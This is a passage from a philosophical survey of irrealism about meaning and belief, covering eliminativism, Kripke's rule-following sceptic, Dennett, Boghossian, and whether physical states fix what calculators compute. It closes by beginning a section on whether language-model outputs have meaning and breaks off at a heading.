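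According to Devitt, an eliminativist needs both a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe, explain and predict what people do. Stich's syntactic theory of mind was one attempt to provide such an alternative. Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, mention two others: Quine's behaviourist account of language and Churchland's later "state space" semantics. Taste provides a simple example of Churchland's idea. If the tongue has four kinds of receptor, we can record its response to a food as four numbers, which fix a point in a four-dimensional space. Peaches and apricots will be close together in this space, and anchovies will be far from both. Churchland hoped to treat all thinking as movement through spaces of this sort, with a dimension for each neuron.

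This explains well why peaches taste like apricots, but it is much less clear what would replace "She believes that the last train leaves at noon", which helps to explain why she is running. Devitt judged in 1990 that no eliminativist had come close to meeting either demand.

### Phlogiston and the stars

Stich took eliminativism seriously in 1983, but in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996) he thought that he and Churchland had both relied on a bad inference. They had argued that "belief" is a term of folk psychology, that folk psychology is badly mistaken, and that there are therefore no beliefs. But ancient astronomers were badly mistaken about the stars, which some thought were fixed to a rotating sphere, and nobody concludes from this that there are no stars.

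Concluding that the things a false theory mentions do not exist requires a view about how the theory's words refer. On a description theory, "belief" refers to whatever fits most of what folk psychology says about beliefs. If nothing comes close, the word refers to nothing, like "phlogiston". On a causal theory, "belief" refers to whatever states people have been dealing with when they used the word, however wrong they were about those states. William Lycan used a causal theory to argue that we could be wrong about nearly everything we say about beliefs and still have them.

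Stich then asked how anyone could find out which theory of reference is right. If the theory is meant to capture our intuitions about what words refer to, it is unclear why those intuitions should settle what exists. If it is meant to describe a relation that some science needs, nobody has shown which relation that is. He concluded that a theory of reference could not decide whether there are beliefs. He also suggested that we may have no general principle for saying that stars exist and phlogiston does not, and that accidents of personality and politics may have influenced such decisions.

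That last suggestion is hard to accept for phlogiston, but the criticism of the inference is right. The eliminativist also cannot easily repair the inference by defending a description theory, since she denies that any word refers in the sense that such theories try to explain. She can avoid the subject of reference by saying that there are no beliefs, but she then has to explain why we should say this instead of saying that beliefs are rather different from what we thought. A list of folk psychology's mistakes does not settle that question.

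### Is eliminativism self-refuting?

Many people's first reaction to eliminativism is that nobody could believe it. Devitt sets out the reasoning as follows.

1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. So she believes that there are no beliefs.
3. So there is at least one belief, and her position is incoherent.

Lynne Rudder Baker called denying that there are beliefs "cognitive suicide". But step 2 describes the eliminativist in terms of the theory she rejects. She would say that when she utters the sentence she is in some other state, which a better theory will describe. Churchland answered with a parody. People once held that a vital spirit makes living things alive. One of them might have argued that anyone who denies this must have no vital spirit, so he is dead and his words mean nothing. The argument is plainly bad because it assumes that only vital spirit can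 keep a speaker alive.

The parody shows that the charge of self-refutation begs the question, but not that eliminativism is plausible. Biologists can now explain in some detail how a speaker stays alive without vital spirit, whereas eliminativists can say much less about what they are doing when they assert that there are no beliefs. Devitt thinks this gap counts against eliminativism, perhaps heavily, but only as a missing explanation counts against any theory.

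Others find it obvious that they have beliefs, since they can tell what they believe without investigation. Wright (2002), in *What Could Antirealism about Ordinary Psychology Possibly Be?*, calls this more of a protest than an argument. People who learn to talk about beliefs become able to say what they believe in this way, and what they say generally makes sense of their behaviour. An eliminativist can accept this and deny that these people are reporting anything. Her position is still surprising, because she has to explain why the practice works so well if people report nothing by it.

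### Saying that Ida means addition

A non-factualist does not have to treat the practice as a mistake. Kripke found a position of this kind in Wittgenstein, and called it a sceptical solution because it grants the sceptic's claim that no fact about Ida makes it true that she means addition by "plus". Hume had treated causes similarly. He argued that we never observe one event *making* another happen, and explained our talk of causes by our habit of expecting one sort of event to follow another.

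Kripke's Wittgenstein asks when people are entitled to say "Ida means addition" and what use it is to them to say it, rather than what would make it true. Ida may say that she means addition when she feels confident that she knows how to go on. If we considered her alone, we could say nothing more, because whatever seemed right to her would count as right. But her teacher can check Ida's answers against her own. The teacher may say that Ida means addition if Ida nearly always gives the same answers to easy sums as the teacher would, and if her mistakes in harder ones look like slips in adding. If Ida insists that 68 plus 57 is 5, the teacher will withdraw the claim.

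Kripke illustrates the use of such remarks with a grocer. A customer who asks for five apples expects the grocer to count as she does, and if the bill requires adding 68 and 57, she expects him to get 125. When we say that someone means addition, we admit him to the group of people whose sums we are prepared to rely on. Someone who kept giving answers that fitted quus would lose his place in that group.

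According to Kripke's Wittgenstein, we say that people all mean addition because they agree about sums. This reverses the usual explanation, that they agree because they all mean addition. On this view, the agreement may have causes in human biology and training, but no fact about what everyone means explains it.

In his 1989 paper on rule-following, Boghossian questioned whether this account needs a community. We could say that people are entitled to assert that Ida means addition if she has given the sum for most of the questions anyone has asked her. That condition doesn't mention anyone else's answers. Kripke can reply that whoever asserts this must still check Ida's answers against their own, which seems right. But then the account requires only that someone assess Ida, not that she belong to a community.

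### When everybody is wrong

A more familiar objection is that a whole community can make a mistake. Suppose a remote village's only multiplication table has a misprint that gives 7 times 8 as 54, and all the villagers learn it by heart. If the right answer were whatever the community agreed on, 54 would be right in the village.

Kripke explicitly denies holding that the community's answers *make* an answer right. That would be another dispositional theory, with the same difficulties about finitude and error. The sceptical solution specifies only when people may call an answer right. A villager who lays out seven rows of eight pebbles and counts 56 may say that everyone has been wrong, and once the others count the pebbles, they will probably agree with her.

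This answers the objection if someone eventually finds the mistake, but mistakes that nobody will ever find are harder to deal with. Most of us think there are probably some errors that everyone now makes. The sceptical solution allows us to say so, since people have discovered such errors in the past, but it cannot explain what would make that claim true. If our word "horse" applies to horses and not to cows in fog, then we are wrong to call a particular cow in fog a horse, even if nobody ever looks at it again. This seems to be a fact about our word as well as about the cow. A non-factualist has to treat it as one more thing we are entitled to say.

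Some readers deny that Kripke's Wittgenstein is a non-factualist. George Wilson argued in the 1990s that the sceptic assumes that if Ida means addition, some prior fact about her must have fixed the standard for all her answers. We could reject this assumption and still hold that she means addition. Alex Byrne argued in 1996 that Kripke's Wittgenstein denies only that facts about meaning consist in facts of some other kind.

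Kripke's book contains evidence for their reading. He says that he does not want to ban ordinary talk of "the fact that" someone meant addition, and he attributes to Wittgenstein the view that to call a statement true is just to affirm it. On that view, anyone entitled to say that Ida means addition may also say that it is true, and a fact, that she does. But Kripke also sums up the sceptic's conclusion by saying that nobody could mean anything by any word, and the sceptical solution is supposed to accept what the sceptic has shown. Wilson can answer that the conclusion follows only if we keep the assumption about prior facts.

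If Wilson and Byrne are right, the sceptical solution is close to non-reductive realism. The remaining difference is that a realist would normally explain people's agreement about sums by what those people mean, and Kripke's Wittgenstein refuses to.

### Dennett's real patterns

Dennett also thinks that talk of belief is useful because it helps us predict what other people will do, but he says more about why. We could in principle predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, believes that its queen is in danger, and will do what is sensible given that belief and desire. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. He holds that anything whose behaviour we can predict well enough in this way has beliefs, whatever is inside it.

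Critics took Dennett to mean that beliefs are convenient fictions. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he replied that the intentional stance works because it captures a pattern in behaviour. Suppose a row of a hundred dots has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, except that dots 17 and 64 are the wrong colour. That description is complete, and it is shorter than a list of every dot's colour. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than a complete list, even if nobody has noticed it. A Martian who predicted every human movement from physics alone would miss the pattern we describe when we say that people believe and want things.

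On this view "Arabella believes that the cat is crying" can be true, so Dennett is not an error theorist. He is not clearly a non-factualist either, because the pattern is there whether or not anyone takes the stance. But he accepts that two people may describe a messy pattern differently, each treating different dots as exceptions, and that both descriptions may be equally good. Dennett thinks there are facts about what people believe, but that they are less precise than a realist like Fodor would expect.

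Wright objects that taking the intentional stance is itself an intentional state. Someone who treats a chess computer as if it wanted to win must suppose something about it, and if there is a fact about what *she* supposes, not all talk of attitudes is a useful fiction. He adds that it would be bizarre to regard one's own beliefs as a device for avoiding surprise at what one does next. The first is a good objection to the view that beliefs are fictions, but it has little force against the view in "Real Patterns", because the observer's supposing is a pattern in her own behaviour and does not need a second observer to make it real. The second objection is harder to answer, because people do not usually find out what they believe by looking for patterns in what they do.

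### Thoughts and words together

Irrealists have mostly focused either on the content of thoughts, as Churchland does, or on the content of words, as Kripke's Wittgenstein does. Most writers on irrealism doubt that one can keep content for thoughts and give it up for words, or the reverse.

It is hard to deny content only to language or only to thought. Suppose there are facts about what Ida thinks and intends, but the sceptic shows that nothing else about her fixes what she means by "plus". As Littlejohn explains, a realist could then follow Grice and say that Ida's intentions give the word its meaning. To block this answer, the sceptic has to argue against facts about what she intends as well. Now suppose that sentences have content and thoughts do not. This conflicts with the idea that words mean what they do by convention, since conventions depend on what people believe and intend. Wright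 reports that Boghossian gave a different reason for treating the two together. The main arguments against mental content, such as those of Quine and Stich, don't rely on anything specific to the mind, so if they work at all, they work against content of every kind.

The encyclopedia entry *Content, Mental* notes that philosophers disagree about whether words get their content from thoughts or, in some cases, thoughts from words. The case for treating the content of words and thoughts alike does not depend on settling that disagreement. If causal links with horses could give the word "horse" its content, similar links could presumably give content to a state of someone's brain. A philosopher who wanted to accept one kind of content and reject the other would have to find a relation that gives content to noises and ink marks but could not give it to neurons.

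### Boghossian's argument that irrealism is incoherent

If irrealism about content has to cover sentences, it also covers the sentences irrealists use to state it. Boghossian argued in 1990 that both forms of irrealism are therefore self-contradictory. His argument is more careful than the charge of cognitive suicide, because it does not begin by assuming that the irrealist has beliefs. He takes having a truth condition to be the core of having content. His argument against error theory goes roughly as follows.

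1. According to the error theorist, every sentence of the form "*S* has the truth condition that *p*" is false.
2. A sentence is false only if it has a truth condition and things are not as that condition requires.
3. So sentences that attribute truth conditions have truth conditions themselves.
4. But if nothing has content, no sentence has a truth condition.

Devitt replies that "true" and "false" can each be understood in two ways. On a *deflationary* understanding, "true" is just a convenience. Someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's conjecture says can still endorse it by saying "Goldbach's conjecture is true", but they say no more about the world than if they had stated the conjecture itself. On a *robust* understanding, truth is a substantial property that helps to explain how language works. The eliminativist rejects robust truth but can still use "true" and "false" in the deflationary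 sense. When she says that "*S* has the truth condition that *p*" is always false, she means only that no sentence has a robust truth condition, and her saying so doesn't imply that any sentence has one.

Boghossian conceded in a reply that this version escapes his original argument, as Devitt and Rey point out. He still held that the error theorist must choose between positions that are all incoherent. One of them is that attributions of robust truth conditions are robustly false, which is a contradiction. Devitt had already complained that Boghossian begged the question by describing the eliminativist's position in terms she rejects. Boghossian was puzzled by this, and asked how a statement of a position could beg the question against it. Devitt and Rey answer that nobody who thinks that nothing is robustly true or false would say that those attributions are robustly false.

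His argument against non-factualism is more intricate.

1. According to the non-factualist, "has the truth condition that *p*" does not stand for a property.
2. She also holds that sentences of the form "*S* has the truth condition that *p*" do not have truth conditions, because they are not meant to state facts.
3. Whether a sentence is true depends on its truth condition and on how the world is. If there is no fact about its truth condition, there is no fact about whether it is true. So by step 1, "true" does not stand for a property.
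4. On a deflationary view of truth, every meaningful declarative sentence has a truth condition. "Ida means addition" is true if and only if Ida means addition, and there is nothing more to say. So step 2 makes sense only if truth is robust, in which case "true" does stand for a property.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other.

Devitt and Rey reject step 4. They agree that the non-factualist denies that certain sentences have *robust* truth conditions, but one can deny that things have a property without accepting that the property exists. Someone who says that no river is divine need not accept that there is a property of divinity. This seems right. It also answers a further argument in Boghossian's reply, that even an eliminativist who uses deflationary truth must make the same contradictory denials about robust truth.

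Miraglia places the ambiguity in the phrase "has a truth condition". In an undemanding sense, a sentence has one if it fits the pattern "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". In a more demanding sense, only sentences that people use to state facts have truth conditions. The non-factualist can hold that "Ida means addition" has a truth condition only in the first sense.

Wright accepts steps 1 to 4, suitably understood, but thinks that step 5 uses "stands for a property" in two senses. He proposes that the non-factualist call a sentence "true" only if it states a fact, and "correct" if we may properly assert it. Correct sentences include some about what is funny and, on this view, some about what people mean. "True" is then more than a deflationary device, because some properly assertible sentences are not true. But the claim that a sentence is true can itself only be correct,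 not true, because it is partly about what the sentence means. These claims conflict only if it must be a matter of *fact* which sentences state facts, and the non-factualist has every reason to deny that.

Boghossian had ruled this out in a footnote, saying that truth cannot be both robust and deflationary, so a theorist has to choose. Wright answers that, on this proposal, different words, or the same word in different subjects, mark different achievements, so nobody is proposing a single concept that is both.

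Wright admits that this escape has a drawback. Non-factualism about content is itself a claim about what certain sentences mean, so by its own standards it is at best correct, not true. If correct opinions about meaning are like correct opinions about what is funny, then someone who rejects non-factualism after hearing all the arguments for it need not have missed anything. This is awkward for a philosopher who set out to show that realists about meaning are wrong, though it is not a contradiction.

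Another worry is that non-factualism will spread to every subject. If there is no fact about what "Snow is white" means, then by step 3 there is no fact about whether it is true. But "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, so apparently there is no fact about whether snow is white. Perry (2010), in *Semantic and Global Irrealism*, accepts that irrealism about meaning leads to irrealism about molecules and mountains, and defends this result against the charge that it is incoherent.

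The last step of this reasoning is doubtful. If English speakers had used "white" for the colour of coal, snow would still have been white, but the sentence "Snow is white" would have been false. So the truth of the sentence depends on its meaning as well as on the colour of snow. A non-factualist can say that she takes the meaning for granted whenever she calls the sentence true, and that only the meaning is not a matter of fact. But she must explain how her own statements about snow can state facts if there are no facts about what they mean. Wright calls the suspicion that she cannot do this "hard to clinch".

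### From the four arguments to irrealism

Neither form of irrealism has turned out to be contradictory, so the remaining question is whether there are good reasons to accept one. Miraglia observes that error theorists and non-factualists agree about which facts are missing. There are no winged horses, yet we conclude only that "There is a winged horse in the stable" is false. A lack of facts therefore does not show that a sentence was never meant to state one. To show that, we also have to look at what people use the sentence for.

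People seem to use sentences about belief to give information. If a doctor tells a colleague that a patient believes she has already taken her pills, the colleague will act on the remark just as on a report of the patient's temperature. This makes non-factualism about belief look less natural than non-factualism about what is funny, and to that extent favours error theory over non-factualism. But people who act on such remarks usually succeed, which favours realism over both.

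Quine's argument from indeterminacy supports non-factualism more than error theory. Wright explains the connection by comparing a statement of fact with a photograph. If two photographs of the same scene at the same moment conflict, a camera must have malfunctioned or someone must have misused one. Similarly, if our statements about a subject represent facts, then whenever two people disagree about it, at least one of them has made a mistake or lacks evidence. But if Quine is right, two interpreters could disagree about what a speaker believes even if both had all the evidence and neither had made a mistake. It would then appear that interpreting people does not represent facts about them.

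A realist can resist the argument by saying that one interpreter is wrong about a fact that no evidence could reveal. Quine ridiculed this view as "the myth of the museum", in which meanings are exhibits and words are their labels, but it is not contradictory. The argument also applies only where blameless interpreters would disagree. If every acceptable interpretation of Arabella has her believing that the cat is crying, the argument allows it to be a fact that she believes this.

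Wright also notices that this route to irrealism undermines another. Churchland and others worry that nothing in the brain corresponds to our descriptions of belief, which assumes that those descriptions are meant to say what is in the brain. If Quine's argument shows that they were never meant to represent anything, they cannot have misrepresented the brain. So an irrealist can't strengthen the case just by adding Quine's argument to Churchland's.

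Stich's holism supports neither conclusion by itself. It would lead to error theory, the view that nothing has content, if we added the premise that whatever science has no use for does not exist. Davidson's irreducibility would lead to the same view if we added that everything real reduces to the physical. But the first premise would also rule out weeds and furniture, and the second would rule out checkmates.

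Kripke's Wittgenstein comes closest to supporting irrealism directly, since the sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means. Someone who thinks the missing fact would have been too queer to exist can follow Mackie and call our talk of meaning a mistake, or follow the sceptical solution and give the talk another purpose. Boghossian describes another route to non-factualism. If saying what someone means is saying how she ought to use a word, and if judgements about what people ought to do don't state facts, as Allan Gibbard was inclined to think, then attributions of meaning don't state facts either. But meaning addition does not seem to oblige Ida to do anything, so the first premise is doubtful. Also, on Gibbard's kind of view, such judgements express states of mind. Wright sees much the same problem here as with treating beliefs as fictions, since there needs to be a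 fact about which state of mind is expressed.

If the sceptic's argument were sound, irrealism would be hard to avoid. But the argument works only if neither a disposition nor an irreducible state could be the fact in question, and Kripke did not rule out either. Quine's argument leaves more room for an irrealism limited to the points on which good interpretations differ. There may be no fact about whether Davidson was wrong about the colour of certain things or used "green" a little oddly, even though it is a fact that he believed grass was green.

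## Do a computer's physical states fix what it computes?

One might say that Ida means addition by "plus" because her brain runs a program for addition, as a pocket calculator does. Functionalists think, more generally, that what a state does makes it a mental state, whatever it is made of. A mechanical adding machine carries a 1 by turning a gear, and an electronic one does it by sending a pulse. On this view, a brain and a computer could similarly have the same thought.

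Kripke replied that it is just as hard to say what makes a calculator add. He sketched the argument in a footnote to his 1982 book and developed it in lectures in 1984. Burgess (2016) explains in *Kripke on Functionalism* that Kripke stressed he was speaking for himself in the lectures, not for Wittgenstein.

### A calculator that fell from the sky

If multiplying means giving the product of any two numbers, then no machine multiplies, because every machine has a limited memory and eventually wears out. A machine with a fixed memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time, since it only has to store the carry. But as Kripke explained, it can't multiply numbers of any length.

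Burgess defines a function called *nultiplication*, which gives the product of two numbers if they are both below N and 0 otherwise. He sets N at some power of ten larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Everything any calculator will ever do fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

Kripke argued that physics does not determine what counts as breaking down, so it doesn't help to reply that the calculator *would* give the product of larger numbers if it didn't run out of memory or break down. A melted wire is a fault in a lamp, but a fuse is designed to melt. Likewise, a machine malfunctions only relative to a program. A calculator that started giving 0 for numbers above N could be either a faulty multiplier or a working nultiplier.

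Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) gives a fuller version of Kripke's case against functionalism and sets out the resulting circle. To work out which function a machine computes, we have to idealise its behaviour by setting aside its breakdowns, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know which function it computes.

We avoid the circle with real calculators because we know what their designers intended. We could not do this with a calculator that, in Kripke's phrase, just fell from the sky, and we cannot do it with a brain, which had no human designer. God might have designed the brain, but few functionalists want to rely on that, and Burgess adds that God would also have to tell us what he intended. Feser (2012) argues in *Kripke contra computationalism* that God's intentions would not solve the problem anyway, because the meaning of our thoughts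 would then be in God's mind and not in ours.

Burgess denies that natural selection can take the place of a designer and give organs purposes, since Darwin's theory explains what the heart does but not what it is *for*. Millikan would disagree, but even on her account of functions, it is hard to see how selection could have favoured multiplication over nultiplication, because nobody's ancestors ever multiplied numbers above N. Buechner argues more generally that for any program evolution might have given us, some other program would have been equally good for survival.

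Kripke thought his argument worked against every form of functionalism, but Burgess cannot see how it applies to the form that David Lewis defended. According to Lewis, to be in pain is to be in a state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes people want relief. Burgess has other objections to Lewis's account, but the account does not compare the brain with an ideal machine that never breaks down, and the word "typically" allows for exceptions. Kripke's argument is a more serious problem for a functionalist account of what it is to mean addition by "plus", since meaning addition is supposed to settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

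### AND or OR

We can be unsure what a circuit computes even if it never breaks down. A logic gate is a small circuit whose output voltage depends on its input voltages. One such gate has a high output if at least one of its two inputs is high. Engineers use high and low voltages to stand for "true" and "false", and they can choose which stands for which.

| Inputs | Output | If high means true and low means false | If high means false and low means true |
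|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | True, true: true | False, false: false |
| High, low | High | True, false: true | False, true: false |
| Low, high | High | False, true: true | True, false: false |
| Low, low | Low | False, false: false | True, true: true |

The third column is the table for OR, which is true if at least one input is true, and the last column is the table for AND, which is true only if both are. The voltages don't make either labelling the right one.

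Suppose we connect the gate to a burglar alarm, so that an open window sends a high voltage and a high output rings the bell. We can say that the bell rings if one window *or* the other is open or, equivalently, that it stays silent if one window *and* the other are shut. There may be no fact about whether the gate is "really" computing OR or AND, but we don't need one to use the alarm to find out whether a window is open.

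The choice of labels also leaves a good deal fixed. However we label the voltages, three rows of the table will have the same output and the fourth will have a different one. So no labeling can make the gate compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is true, because that function is true in two rows and false in two.

We can sometimes get exclusive OR by grouping voltages differently. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, by Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, describes a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is 7–10 volts if exactly one input is in that range, 0–3 volts if both inputs are at 0–3, and 4–6 volts otherwise. If we count everything from 4 volts up as "true", the gate computes OR. If we count only 7–10 volts as "true", it computes exclusive OR. The paper calls this *functional* indeterminacy, because it concerns which physical states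 we treat as the same. It calls the choice between AND and OR *interpretative* indeterminacy, because it concerns what those states stand for.

Being able to interpret one physical process as different computations has practical uses. A slide rule adds lengths, but engineers used it to multiply, because its makers spaced the marks so that each length stands for the logarithm of a number. Similarly, a device that takes 2 and 3 and gives 5 can be read as multiplying 4 by 8 to get 32, if we take each state *x* to stand for 2 to the power *x*.

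This matters to neuroscientists because brains have no labels on them. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf urge caution about explaining what a group of neurons does by saying that it computes a particular function. Papayannopoulos and colleagues are more hopeful in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science*. They argue that the methods scientists use to choose between physical hypotheses can also give them good reason to prefer one account of what a system computes. This is probably true, but it doesn't show that the preferred account is the only correct one, just as having good reason to use the Celsius scale for some purpose doesn't make it the only correct temperature scale.

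Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, settles which function a system computes. Gualtiero Piccinini thinks it depends on how the system interacts with its immediate surroundings. Others think it depends on what scientists are trying to explain. Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that it depends on content, meaning what the system's states represent in the world. Many functionalists hoped to explain how brain states get their content by saying which computations the brain performs. If Shagrir is right, they can't, because we need to know the content first to identify the computations.

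### Could a stone run a program?

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the much stronger claim that almost any object runs almost any program. Searle said that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in it matched the program's structure. Putnam argued for a similar view in 1988, after giving up the functionalism he had helped to invent.

A very simple program illustrates Putnam's method. A lamp has a button that switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. The lamp is off. Someone presses the button, waits, and presses it again, so the lamp goes through the states off, on, on, off. Meanwhile a stone is warming in the sun, and its temperature at the same four moments is 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. If we let "off" stand for being at 20 or 23 degrees and "on" for 21 or 22, the stone has gone through the same sequence as the lamp. Since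 no two moments in the stone's history are exactly alike, we could match it to any other sequence in the same way.

David Chalmers replied that a system running a program must go through the right sequence of states for the inputs it gets, and must also be one that would have gone through the right states if the inputs had been different. If nobody had pressed the button the first time, the lamp would have stayed off, but the stone would still have warmed to 21 degrees, which we agreed to call "on". So the stone isn't running the lamp's program. Chalmers added that the states of a complex program have parts, and that a machine running it must have separate physical parts that affect one another as the program requires.

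I think this is a good answer to Putnam and Searle. It does not identify a single program for each object, but Chalmers never claimed it would. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that their three-range gate meets his conditions whichever way we group the voltages. Chalmers accepts that some systems perform several computations at once and does not consider this a problem.

### Plus, quus and running out of room

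Chalmers's reply also deals with quus as Kripke first defined it. Suppose nobody has ever used a certain calculator for a number as large as 57. Its circuits still determine that it would display 125 if someone entered 68 plus 57. A calculator for quus would need an extra part that responded to the size of the numbers, and an engineer could open the case and check for one.

Relabelling the calculator's states can't make it compute quus. The calculator shows different displays for 60 plus 10 and 60 plus 11, whereas quus gives 5 for both. If each display stands for a different number, no choice of labels can make both displays stand for 5.

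A difficulty remains with numbers too big for the machine. Some simple processors store each number in eight binary digits, so the largest number they can hold is 255. If we ask such a processor to add 200 and 100, it gives 44, which is 300 minus 256. We could say that it is an adder giving a wrong answer because the sum is too big to store, or that it is correctly doing a kind of arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 255, much as a clock starts again after 12. Programmers use it both ways. Its physical structure determines that it will give 44, but not whether 44 is a mistake.

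Stabler (1987) argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that we can say what a machine computes without circular reasoning. His example was a wire that transmits electrical pulses. If three pulses go in, three come out, so the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. According to Stabler, a machine computes a function if physical laws guarantee that it would give the right outputs if it kept operating normally for long enough.

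In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) supposes that the wire can carry no more than ten pulses and that nothing comes out if we put in more. The wire then fits another function just as well, *quidentity*, which returns any number up to ten unchanged and returns 0 for any larger number. Ramos-Díaz agrees with Buechner that Stabler's definition is circular. If the wire's job is to compute quidentity, then it is operating normally when eleven pulses go in and nothing comes out.

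The charge of circularity is right about the word "normal", but Stabler could do without that word. He could say, without mentioning a function, that the wire would pass on eleven pulses if it stayed below a certain temperature. But he can't get from physics a reason to consider that change to the wire rather than another. With the eight-digit processor, there is at least an obvious change to consider. It adds with eight nearly identical circuits, each of which passes a carry to the next. If we attached eight more in the same way, it would give 300.

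Lewis's followers would say that this is the right way to extend the machine because addition is a more natural function than its rivals, regardless of what anyone thinks. Burgess compares the idea to a crystal that splits along a plane running right through the stone, even though the jeweller's taps are few and clumsy. He can't bring himself to believe this of multiplication, though he offers no argument against it.

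I think we can accept much of Kripke's argument without finding computers mysterious. The physical facts settle what a calculator would do with every input it can take, and what would happen if we gave it more parts like those it has. Whether it is a limited adder or a perfect example of something else depends on what people want it for. Buechner (2018) goes further, suggesting in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* that we may never know what computers are. But we are not usually puzzled about what a fuse is, even though we also need to know its purpose to say when it has failed.

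### Ross's argument that thinking is not wholly physical

It is harder to claim that whether *Ida* is adding depends on what other people want her for. James Ross used this contrast between people and machines in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (1992) to argue that thinking is not wholly physical.

1. No physical process is determinate between functions. Whatever it does, it fits addition no better than it fits some function incompatible with addition.
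2. Formal thinking, such as adding or reasoning logically, is determinate. If Ida is adding, she is not doing something that would equally count as computing another function.
3. So formal thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross says "wholly" because he allows that thinking may need a physical medium, as speech needs sound.

Ross supports the first premise with the examples of quus and grue. Running a machine for longer will not show that it is adding, because the machine may wear out, or the universe may even end, before the first case in which addition differs from the rival function. Infinitely many results would not be enough either, since two functions can agree on every even number and differ on odd ones. Ross says that a machine "adds the way puppets walk", and concludes that it does not really add.

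Ross defends the second premise by appealing to what valid reasoning requires. Suppose Ida reasons that if it is raining the match is off, that it is raining, and that the match is therefore off. Her reasoning is valid because no argument of that form leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross infers that this one piece of reasoning must definitely have that form. If it could equally well be said to have a form that sometimes leads from true premises to a false conclusion, it would not be valid.

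To the objection that people do not really add either, but only approximate addition as a door approximates a perfect rectangle, Ross answers that this would rule out logic and mathematics. He also thinks the objection defeats itself, because denying that we add requires a definite idea of addition, and having that idea is already the kind of determinate thinking that the objector says is impossible.

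The most obvious reply to Ross is that Kripke's sceptic denies his second premise. Ross takes from Kripke the idea that finitely many answers fit many functions, but Kripke's sceptic applied it to everything about Ida, including her private thoughts. Ross thinks Kripke's argument supports a different conclusion. We are certain that we add, so if nothing physical could be adding, we are not merely physical.

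Feser (2013) defends Ross in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, saying that Kripke's arguments about the mind concern sensations and mental images, which followers of Aristotle regard as bodily. These arguments do not affect the grasp of abstract concepts, any more than they affect Frege's view that words express senses. But calling Ida's grasp of a sense immaterial does not answer the sceptic, who can still ask what makes it true that she has grasped that sense and not another. An immaterial mind would also have done only finitely many sums, and we would still want to know what about it settled the answers to the rest. Ross may reply that its grasp of addition is simply determinate and that nothing further explains this. A materialist who believes in primitive facts about meaning could say the same about Ida.

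The first premise is also open to doubt. Ross shows that many functions fit the results of a physical process. He says this remains true however closely we describe the process's inner workings, but his argument has the same gap as Quine's argument about translation. Describing rival functions does not show that two physically identical people in identical surroundings could differ in whether they were adding.

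Ramos-Díaz makes a similar argument and tries to fill the gap by claiming that a machine whose physical properties can't exclude either of two incompatible rules would have to follow both at once, which is impossible. But a machine can fit a rule without following it. If all the pubs in a street have red doors, a person who walks past every pub fits both the rule "Never enter a pub" and the rule "Never enter a building with a red door", but may be following neither.

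A materialist can also reject the demand for perfect determinacy. Wein (2013) writes in *Purity of form and function* that he sees no good reason to think reasoning requires the "pure forms" Ross describes. On this view, Ida adds because she uses a certain method, applies it to new numbers and corrects her slips, and nothing in her mind has to contain the answer to every sum. This view rejects only Ross's account of what adding involves. Ross would say it also denies that Ida adds, but it doesn't, so it doesn't have the absurd consequences he describes.

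### Brains and calculators

Kripke's argument applies to a calculator whatever it is made of. Brains also have limited memories and break down, so if the argument shows that a calculator's physical states do not determine what it computes, it seems to show the same about brains. Anyone who accepts the argument for calculators but rejects it for people has to name something that brains, or people, have and calculators lack.

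Kripke's treatment of calculators works only if people's intentions are already definite. We said that a calculator is a multiplier because its designer meant it to multiply. If nothing about her makes it true that she had multiplication in mind and not nultiplication, her intentions can't settle what the calculator computes.

Ross says the difference is an immaterial power of thought, which is hard to accept without some idea of how such a power would make that difference. A less extravagant suggestion is evolutionary history, but calculators have a comparable history, since manufacturers copy the designs that work and drop the others.

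A more promising difference is that Ida uses her own answers. If she gets a sum wrong and buys too few biscuits, she will find out and can recheck the sum. A pocket calculator does nothing with the number it displays, so whether 44 is a mistake matters only to the person pressing the keys. This would explain why we need to know about other people's purposes to say what the calculator is doing, but not to say what Ida is doing.

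However, a computer could be like a brain in this respect. We could build a robot that ordered biscuits for a crowd, counted the people left without one, and adjusted its method of adding until the numbers matched. A critic could object that this assumes the robot is trying to feed everybody, which also depends on how we interpret its states. But we make the same kind of assumption about Ida, and on Lewis's approach both assumptions are legitimate provided no other assignment of aims and beliefs makes as much sense of what Ida and the robot do.

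## Do the words a language model produces have definite meaning?

A language model is a neural network that engineers have trained to predict text. A chatbot uses one to answer in whole sentences, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", which seem to mean something regardless of what anyone decides. By contrast, the users of a pocket calculator decide what the number it displays represents.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates how probable every possible next token is. During training it does this for a huge amount of human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, which may total more than a hundred billion, to make the token that actually came next more probable. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in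 *The Vector Grounding Problem*, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Companies usually then train the model further. People rate its answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and more training makes highly rated answers more likely. To write a reply, the model picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

When a model produces the sentence about Madrid, we can ask whether the sentence has its usual English meaning, whether the model means anything *by* it, as a person does when she tells a friend the answer, and whether the model believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The answers may differ. If someone who knows no Spanish reads a Spanish sentence aloud, the sentence means something even though she doesn't know what she is saying.

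### A bat in the window

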